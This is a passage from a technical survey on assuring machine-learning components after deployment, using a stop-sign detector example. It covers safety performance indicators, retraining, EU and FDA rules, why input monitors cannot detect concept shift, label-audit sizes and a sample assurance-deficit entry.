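In a driving simulator, the SPI counts a frame as a violation if the component misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. A ten-frame window with two violations gives the SPI a belief of 8/12, a disbelief of 2/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12. If the engineers added these ten frames to the 2,440 earlier results, the belief in the claim would fall only from 0.956 to 0.955. Herd and Heinemann want a stronger reaction, so their rule first combines the two opinions and then moves part of the belief in the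 claim to disbelief, in proportion to the SPI's disbelief. A window without violations slightly raises the belief in the claim.

In the simulation, a group of partly hidden cones caused violations. Belief dropped immediately and then recovered slowly. In another scenario, much of the uncertainty remained after a short night drive because the drive gave too few observations.

The result is only a demonstration, and there is no evidence yet that the confidence values predict safety. The result also depends on the chosen threshold. If the component's miss rate rose from 4.3% to 10%, and every frame showed five cones with independent misses, fewer than 1% of frames would count as violations and about 92% of windows would have none. Confidence in the claim would rise in most windows, even though the component was missing more than twice as many cones. An SPI that counted every miss would detect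 the increase better.

The simulator also supplies the true position of every cone. A vehicle on the road would need a substitute for this information, such as a cone that appears in later frames or in another sensor's data. The method treats windows as independent, an assumption Herd and Heinemann plan to relax. They recommend that operators react only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum number of observations, so that a brief drop does not set off a series of corrections.

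An SPI can also be badly chosen or badly measured. Herd and Heinemann describe an argument structure by Ratiu and colleagues that includes subgoals on whether the SPIs are sufficient, how the team collects violations and how it responds. Further monitors check the SPIs themselves.

### Tracing an alarm to the affected evidence

After an alarm, engineers have to find out which parts of the safety case it affects. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, partly automate this for a driverless vehicle that carries goods in factories. They store the GSN diagram in a database and give each item of evidence and each assumption a set of tags, such as "braking distance" or "false positive". After an alarm, an incident report or a change such as a new factory layout, a query for the relevant tags returns the items to check.

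Where possible, they also write the evidence or assumption as a formula that a computer can evaluate. One claim is that false detections only cause delays, because a needless stop is harmless. This claim assumes that any vehicle behind keeps at least its own braking distance. If the factory introduces faster vehicles that follow more closely than that, the formula for this assumption becomes false and the tool marks the claim's support in red.

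Cheng and colleagues distinguish three levels of response:

1. If all evidence is still valid, engineers only update the stored values.
2. If some evidence has become invalid, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data.
3. If the argument no longer fits the system, people have to restructure it. This happens, for example, when the component changes from detecting objects to labelling every pixel, because the possible errors are then different.

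For the stop-sign component, a query for "night" would return the night miss rate, the 20% limit and the assumption about street lighting. An alarm from the brightness monitor is harder to trace because it could come from more night driving, a new camera or snow, each of which affects different evidence. A query also finds only what somebody has tagged, so it misses assumptions that nobody wrote down. The tool is a research prototype, and Cheng and colleagues give no figures for the time it saves or the links it misses.

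### What retraining does to the old argument

If the team retrains the component, the old miss count describes a model no longer in use. Without another method, engineers would have to repeat the whole assurance process after every update. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) propose repeating only the parts that a change affects.

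Their process starts before release, when engineers go through the evidence, assumptions and contexts in the safety case and create monitors for the conditions that would invalidate the argument if they changed. If a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, for example, a monitor should detect children's voices. Some monitors work without labels. A car on a UK motorway is unlikely to pass a 30 mph sign, so if satellite positioning places the car on a motorway, a 30 mph sign detection is probably false. A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames also points to a perception error.

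After an alarm, Picardi and colleagues expect people, rather than a computer, to judge its effect on the safety case and record their reasoning in a report. The team may be able to keep the model and restrict how the system operates. If the team has to retrain the model, it should choose a method that limits how much of the assurance work it must repeat. One candidate is transfer learning, which keeps part of a neural network fixed and retrains the rest.

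Applied to the stop-sign component, the old evidence falls into these groups:

| Evidence for the old component | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the labels on old test images | Still valid if the labelling rules are the same |
| Match between test images and the road | Valid only if the shift did not affect it, otherwise new images are necessary |
| Number of misses in the test | Invalid, so the team must run the test again |
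| Day and night miss rates, and the 20% limit | Invalid until the team recalculates them |
| Reference scores for monitors on the model's outputs | Invalid, because the new model gives different scores |

The old miss count does not apply to a retrained network, even if some layers were frozen, because a change in the final layers can alter the output for any image. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for assuring such models in part. Rerunning the test on stored images is inexpensive, because they are already labelled. The team has to keep these images out of the new training data. It should also limit how many versions it tests on them, since each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If ten versions all just fail the target, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as 0.001, ten times the intended 0.0001.

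Lee and colleagues give a pattern for arguing the new top claim, that the system remains acceptably safe after the update. The claim is supported by a formal change procedure, a comparison with the previous version, SPIs that stay within limits set in advance, and records of who approved the new safety case. The update passes the comparison if there is no statistically significant loss of performance. This test is too weak for rare errors, because a sample of 1,000 signs would not reliably reveal even a doubled miss rate. The team should instead require an upper limit on the new miss rate.

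### Legal duties after release

Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment. Most of these duties do not apply directly to road vehicles, which have their own approval rules.

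In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. If the Food and Drug Administration accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new submission for each. The plan is optional and covers only changes to the device, so the maker still needs monitoring to notice changes in the patients or the scanners.

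## Concept shift, its detection and its record as an assurance deficit

Most of the monitors described so far compare new inputs or outputs with old ones. They are easy to run because they do not need the correct outputs, but they can miss concept shift, which changes the relation between inputs and correct outputs. After such a shift, a component can be wrong on images that look exactly as they did before.

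### Why input tests cannot detect it

In two hypothetical worlds, A and B, vehicles meet the same images equally often, so P(x) is the same in both, but some images have a different correct answer in B. A monitor calculates a statistic from n images and the component's outputs on them, and raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold.

1. The component is fixed, so its output on an image depends only on the image. The statistic is therefore a function of the n images alone.
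2. The n images have the same distribution in A and in B, so the statistic does too.
3. The probability of an alarm is therefore the same in both worlds.

If A is the world of the test, the probability that the monitor raises an alarm is its false-alarm rate in A and its power, the probability of detecting the shift, in B. The two are equal, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% detects the shift 1% of the time.

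The proof holds for every statistic, so neither a better statistic nor a larger window helps. It also covers confidence scores, activations inside a network and disagreement between networks that process the same image, because all of these are functions of the image. Souza and colleagues use the same reasoning to dispute Moreno-Torres and colleagues' view that this form of concept shift is easier to handle than a change in both factors.

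*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank company shares, states the limit in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For any test, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a missed shift is at least 1 minus the distance between the distributions of its data before and after the shift. Under pure concept shift this distance is zero for a test that sees only inputs, so the two probabilities add up to at least 1 and the test does no better than a coin toss.

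Experiments show that concept shift can greatly reduce a model's accuracy without being detected. *When to Trust a PFN* injected concept shift into ten datasets and measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores shifted data higher than unshifted data. On nine of the ten datasets, AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without shift, while the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. The monitor did detect prior-probability shifts wherever they noticeably moved P(x), although these shifts barely affected accuracy. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, pure concept shift left every label-free metric exactly unchanged. This result tests the software more than the theory, because a metric calculated from unchanged inputs cannot change.

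The proof requires that the images have the same joint distribution in both worlds, including their order, and that P(x) cover everything the monitor receives. For example, if other drivers start honking at the vehicle after a rule change, a monitor with a microphone receives new data even though the images are the same.

### When concept shift leaves traces

Concept shift often changes P(x) as well. When an authority replaces every stop sign with a new design, both the images and their relation to the labels change, and a test on the inputs may detect the shift. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a detector without labels can find a change in P(x) alone or in both P(x) and P(y|x), but not in P(y|x) alone. Engineers cannot tell from an alarm which of the two detectable changes has occurred, so they still have to label some of the new images.

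Unlabelled data collected during a gradual change can also reveal it. Souza and colleagues draw five snapshots of two classes that move through the feature space. Without labels, the first and last snapshots look nearly the same, although P(y|x) has changed. With the snapshots in between, one can follow each class to its final position. An abrupt change, such as a traffic rule that takes effect at midnight, provides no intermediate snapshots to follow.

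When only P(y|x) changes, Souza and colleagues attribute the change to hidden context, which is information that helps determine the correct answer but is missing from the inputs. When a traffic rule changes, the date is hidden context. If engineers add the date to the input, they can distinguish inputs from before and after the change. But the test set contains no images from after the change, so the concept shift becomes a coverage gap, which engineers can at least see and date.

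In some applications, people deliberately hide concept shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes evasion attacks in which fraudsters change their methods but keep P(x) the same, so label-free detectors miss the change.

### The same input with a new answer

In an invented example, road rules let drivers ignore a stop sign that has faded badly, and the people who label the test images mark such signs as "no stop sign". A new rule then makes faded signs binding because their eight-sided shape is still recognisable. The streets look the same as before, but the component has learned to ignore faded signs and now misses all of them. If one in 1,000 binding signs is faded, the miss rate rises by about 0.001, half the target of 0.002.

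Whether this is concept shift for a given component depends on what its output means. If the component only has to report eight-sided signs, faded or not, the new rule changes none of its correct answers. The mistake is then in the part of the vehicle that decides which signs to obey, and that part's safety case has to address it.

The definition of a disease can change. If a medical society lowers the blood-pressure limit for a diagnosis from 140 to 130, a patient whose reading stays at 135 becomes ill by definition. Hodge and colleagues describe concept shift in general as new knowledge that changes the definition of a label and so moves the boundary between classes. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) presents questions based on medical knowledge that changed over time, to measure how much outdated knowledge language models contain.

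*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) measured the effect of such changes by giving language models multiple-choice questions about current clinical guidelines and corresponding questions about earlier versions. Accuracy on the earlier versions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current ones, so a model that answered 80% of the current questions correctly would have answered 20% to 43% of the older ones correctly. Knowledge that fits one version of a guideline can therefore fit another badly. The change between the two sets of questions is not a pure concept shift, because each older question named the year of the guideline. The test also runs backwards in time, whereas a medical device in use applies knowledge of the old guideline to patients treated under the new one.

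In content moderation, the operator writes the rules. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes a filter for harmful images, shows pictures that an earlier dataset had labelled "violence" but that annotators judged acceptable under the filter's own policy on violence and gore. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) finds that a small clause in a policy can change the correct answer for an image, and that human checkers also misjudge some of these cases.

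### Certified precision when P(y|x) changes

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of prior-probability shift and concept shift on selective predictors, which answer only if a confidence score is high enough and otherwise pass the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the predictor answers, and precision is the share of those answers that are correct. A certificate is a statistical guarantee, calculated from labelled examples, that precision is at least a target, here 0.90.

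The number of labels that a certificate needs depends mostly on how close the true error rate is to the limit. If a predictor reports on 50 groups of cases separately and the limit is 10%, each group needs 450 labelled answers for an 80% chance of getting a certificate when its true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 when it is 9%. A concept shift that raises the error rate from 5% to 9% therefore keeps it within the limit, but proving this takes about 30 times as many labels.

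For the shift experiments, Priye and colleagues trained five models on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant sorted by what the user wants. They ran 30 repetitions for each model. They created a prior-probability shift by increasing the share of requests that the assistant cannot handle, and a concept shift by turning a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests.

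When 30% of requests were out of scope, a predictor that kept its old threshold had a precision of only 0.753. The table shows the result of each repair.

| Shift | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the exact class frequencies | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated frequencies | 0.867 | 0.687 |
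| 5% of confident correct answers become errors | New labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| 10% of confident correct answers become errors | New labels | No certificate | 0 |

Reweighting corrected the prior-probability shift but reduced coverage, and it brought precision back above the target only when it used the exact class frequencies. It cannot correct the concept shift, because P(x) is unchanged and every weight q(x)/p(x) equals 1. New labels helped when 5% of answers changed. When 10% changed, the error rate among even the most confident answers had already reached the permitted 10%, so raising the threshold could not bring precision back above the target.

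The artificial shift is harsher than a rule change in one respect, because Priye and colleagues spread the new errors over confident answers in general, while a rule about faded signs affects one recognisable kind of image. A team that knew about the rule could send only those images to a person and let the model keep answering the rest.

Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor that labels 5% of traffic and checks two signals at 40 points in time, with a strict threshold to allow for the repeated checks. "Within 2,000 probes", it detected 11.3% of a concept shift that affected 2.5% of answers. They do not define a probe or explain the percentage, but it is most likely the share of runs with an alarm, because 17 of the 150 runs is 11.3%.

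The monitor had about 100 labels if "probe" means any request, or 2,000 if it means a labelled request. Suppose the predictor normally gets 5% of its answers wrong and the shift raises this to about 7.5%. With 100 labels, the monitor would find about 5 errors without the shift and 7.5 with it. The normal count varies by about 2, so the monitor would rarely raise an alarm. With 2,000 labels, it would find about 100 errors without the shift and 150 with it. The normal count varies by about 10, so it would nearly always raise an alarm. The reported detection rate of 11.3% therefore fits 100 labels much better. On this reading, the monitor missed the shift in nearly nine out of ten runs, and the predictor could have given up to 50 additional wrong answers in each of them.

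### How many labels an audit needs

If a share q of inputs has a new correct answer, a random sample of n labelled inputs contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For this to be at least 95%,

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

When q is 0.1%, this gives 2,995 labels. But one wrong answer does not prove that anything has changed, because the component also makes ordinary errors. If it normally misses 0.2% of signs, a sample of 2,995 would contain about six ordinary misses and three new ones. A total of nine is not unusual when the average without any change is six.

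The last column of the table shows how many labels are enough to tell the raised miss rate from the old one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the change. The figures are approximate.

| Share of signs with a changed answer | Labels to see at least one changed case | Labels to see the rise above ordinary misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 640 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 27,000 |
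| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2.2 million |

Labellers can keep the component's ordinary errors out of the count by recording two answers for each sign, one under the rules used for the test and one under the rules in force now. A sign whose two answers differ is a changed case whatever the component reported, so 2,995 labels are enough again, provided the labellers make no mistakes. With one mistake per thousand labels, mistakes would be as common as changes, and a second person would have to confirm each apparent change.

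Labellers must also know the correct answer. If they still follow the old guide, they mark faded signs as "no stop sign", which matches the component's output, so the audit finds no error. If they follow a new guide, someone has already noticed the rule change, and the audit only measures its effect. Detecting an unannounced change requires labels from a better source than the image, such as a close-up picture or a visit to the junction. The sample has to come from the road authority's list of signs, because a sample of the component's detections would leave out the signs it missed.

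Labels also arrive late. Suppose a fleet of 100 vehicles passes 2,000 stop signs a day, the team labels 5% of them, and each label takes 14 days. A change that affects 0.1% of signs adds two missed signs a day. The team needs 30 days to collect 2,995 labels, and the last label arrives after 44 days, when the fleet has missed 88 additional signs. If the team instead relies on the rise in the miss rate, it needs about 270 days to collect the labels, and the fleet misses about 570 additional signs before the last one arrives. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that in many fields such feedback is also incomplete, so engineers resort to input tests even though these correlate weakly with actual performance.

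A targeted sample needs far fewer labels if the engineers guess correctly where the change will occur. If unclear and faded signs make up 1% of all signs and contain all the changed cases, then one in ten of them has changed and 29 labels are enough. The engineers still need the random sample to find changes they have not thought of.

The delay also depends on how the team summarises the labels. The monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* tests the running risk, an average over the whole period of use. If the miss rate is 0.2% for 300 days and 0.3% for the next 100, the average over the 400 days is only 0.225%. A separate test on recent labels would react sooner. As in the red-patch example, a constant total of errors could hide a rise in misses, so the team should count misses and false alarms separately.

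### Substitutes for labels

Incident reports cost little to collect and can reveal circumstances that no camera records, but they are rare. If one missed sign in 500 leads to a report, two additional misses a day produce one report every 250 days, and that report may not show that the sign was faded. Misses that other parts of the vehicle catch usually produce no report.

A second channel is useful only if it has information that the image lacks. Two networks that receive the same image disagree exactly as often after a pure concept shift as before it, so their disagreement cannot reveal the shift. Disagreement between models can reveal other kinds of shift, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* lists it among the signs of degradation that an operator can detect without labels. A map from the road authority does add information, because its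 entries change when the legal status of a sign changes.

Suppose the map is wrong about 1% of signs and the component misses 0.2%, so the two normally disagree on about 1.2%. A change that affects 0.1% of signs raises this to 1.3%. Detecting this increase reliably takes about 134,000 comparisons, but they need no labelling, and the fleet makes that many in 67 days. In practice it would take longer, because vehicles pass the same junctions repeatedly, so the comparisons are not independent. The comparison fails completely if the map's makers build it from the component's own detections.

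Content moderators have gone furthest in tracking changes to the rules that define a correct label, because they regularly have to apply new policies. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how experts relabel a fixed set of reference content whenever the policy changes. The difference between the old and new labels, the "policy delta", shows which items have a new correct answer, and the company then tests its human moderators and its models against the new labels. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a less laborious method for a large library of past decisions. Software searches for cases that the new policy may affect, moderators check only those, and the library keeps a record of each version.

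The team behind the stop-sign component could do the same with its 100,000 test images, since only the labels need to change. It could search for faded signs, relabel them under the new rule and recount the misses within days. Images that the search overlooks keep their old labels, so the team should also relabel a random sample of the rest.

| Source | Time to notice a change in 0.1% of signs | Changes it misses |
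|---|---|---|
| Random audit with two answers per sign | About 44 days | Those that the labellers do not know about |
| Incident reports | About 250 days for one report | Those without visible consequences |
| Comparison with an official map | At least 67 days | Those that the map does not record |
| Watching rules and definitions | Before the change, if an authority announces it | Unannounced changes in practice |

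The safety case then has to respond to what these sources reveal. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes an "outer loop", in which engineers use knowledge gained in operation to return to the start of the assurance process. If observations contradict an assumption, the operator may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until the engineers have a new argument. If observations confirm the assumptions, the operator may be able to loosen some restrictions after the engineers re-evaluate the argument.

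### Why the deficit is hard to record

Most assurance deficits, such as missing tests in snow, concern a condition that engineers can name and exclude. With concept shift, they do not know how large the change is, when it starts or which inputs it affects.

If engineers audit 2,995 labels and find no changed case, the share of changed signs was below 0.1% with 95% confidence. They can then substitute this share, c, for the share of out-of-scope inputs in the bound by Kläs and colleagues, which assumes that the component fails on every such input. With c at 0.001, the miss rate in the test can be at most about 0.001, which allows fewer than 64 misses in 100,000 images instead of fewer than 149. If another 0.0005 of signs may be outside the operational design domain (ODD), only about 0.0005 is left for ordinary misses. Reaching the stop-sign test's confidence level of 0.9999 requires 9,206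 labels without a changed case. Even then, the limit on c applies only to the audit period and does not cover later changes.

The onset of concept shift determines which past trips were affected, but a monthly audit can only narrow it to a month. The onset may even predate release. If research shows that doctors have always misread a symptom, every earlier answer based on that reading was wrong, even though the disease has not changed.

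The operator cannot exclude the affected inputs without knowing which they are. Avoiding all junctions with unclear signs, for example, would not help if the legal meaning of a clearly visible sign had changed.

Burton and Herd offer a way to grade a doubt that nobody can put a number on. They combine the four levels of uncertainty by Dow with four classes of severity by Bradley and Drechsler. The severity depends on how much information the assessor has:

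- Certainty means full knowledge of the system.
- Mild uncertainty allows a precise judgement, such as a probability.
- Severe uncertainty allows only a partial or imprecise one.
- Ignorance allows none.

Burton and Herd do not grade concept shift themselves. For the stop-sign component, their scheme could give the following result.

| Level | What the uncertainty concerns | Doubt about concept shift | Severity |
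|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world | Which signs the fleet happens to pass | Mild |
| 2 | Limited evidence, as in a confidence interval | Clean labels still permit a small share of changed signs | Mild with an audit, ignorance without one |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Labels describe past weeks, and labellers may lack the right answer | Severe |
| 4 | Knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work | What could change the correct answer, and when | Severe for announced rules, ignorance for other changes |

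Burton and Herd define a high-confidence safety argument as one with only mild uncertainty at all four levels. This argument falls short at levels 3 and 4, and more labels improve only level 2. The proof also supports their view that nobody can manage ignorance at level 4 from within the system, since a person who reads the traffic regulations can detect the change but a monitor inside the vehicle cannot.

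The grades are judgements, and another assessor might call level 3 mild if the labels came from visits to the junctions. But they are more informative than a single word such as "low" because they show which kind of evidence would help.

### A sample entry

The following entry covers the assumption, listed in the earlier table of conditions, that an unclear shape at a junction is a stop sign as often as it was in the test. The figures are invented but consistent with the calculations above.

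| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement in doubt | An unclear or faded shape at a junction is a binding stop sign as often as in the test. The step from the test miss rate to the road miss rate relies on this assumption. |
| Scope | The current version of the component, on public streets in Germany, for kinds of image that the test covered. Announced rule changes and new sign designs have their own monitored conditions. |
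| Reason | No test on images or outputs can detect the change. Labels cover 5% of signs and arrive after 14 days. |
| Possible effect | Each 0.1% of signs with a changed answer can add 0.001 to the miss rate, against a target of 0.002. The start of a change and the signs it affects are unknown. |
| Grade | Mild at level 2, severe at level 3, ignorance at level 4. |
| Evidence sought | 100 random signs a day from the road authority's list, with two answers each from close-up pictures. 29 unclear or faded signs a week. A monthly comparison with the official map. |
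| Owner | The head of field safety, who has the authority to withdraw the component from use. |
| Review trigger | A confirmed changed case, an incident report about a missed sign, a rise in disagreement with the map, a new labelling guide or a retrained component. In any case, a review every 100 days. |
| Limit on use | The test must show a miss rate of at most 0.001, and the labels from the last 100 days must contain no confirmed changed case. If the review is overdue or fails, the vehicles may drive only with a safety driver. |

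The team needs 9,206 labels to keep c below 0.001 at a confidence level of 0.9999. At 100 labels a day, it has 10,000 after 100 days, so the review interval can be 100 days. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the entry fits naturally at the assurance claim point on the inference from test to road.

### Whether the entry is a formality

A reviewer could object that such an entry does nothing. Nobody can close it, because the relation between images and correct answers can always change again. It would fit almost any machine-learning component with a few words changed, so authors can copy it from one safety case to the next. An entry that admits ignorance at level 4 could also serve mainly to protect its authors if something goes wrong.

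We can judge the objection by asking what deleting the entry would change. Without the sample entry, the team would stop labelling 100 signs a day, the component could pass its test with more than twice as many misses, and the vehicles could keep driving after 100 days without a review. The reviewer would be right about an entry with only the first four fields, because deleting it would change nothing.

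The expiry date matters most because the claim about the road loses its support after that date unless somebody supplies new labels. A GSN diagram doesn't show the age of its evidence, so without the date the argument would still look complete years after the last label. Hodge and colleagues similarly require developers to maintain the safety case throughout operation and to log any violation that would invalidate it. A company could still extend the date routinely, so the entry has to make renewal depend on a label count, not a signature. The owner must also be able to stop the vehicles to enforce the limit on use.

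Even a well-kept entry limits only how long a large change lasts, not its size. Suppose a change affects 1% of signs and adds 20 missed signs a day in the example fleet. The team needs only 299 labels to detect it, which takes three days of sampling, but the labels take another 14 days to arrive. By then the fleet has missed about 340 additional signs. Labelling twice as many signs a day would save less than two days. Cutting the labelling time to two days would let the team find the change after five days and about 100 additional misses, so for large changes faster labels help more than extra ones.
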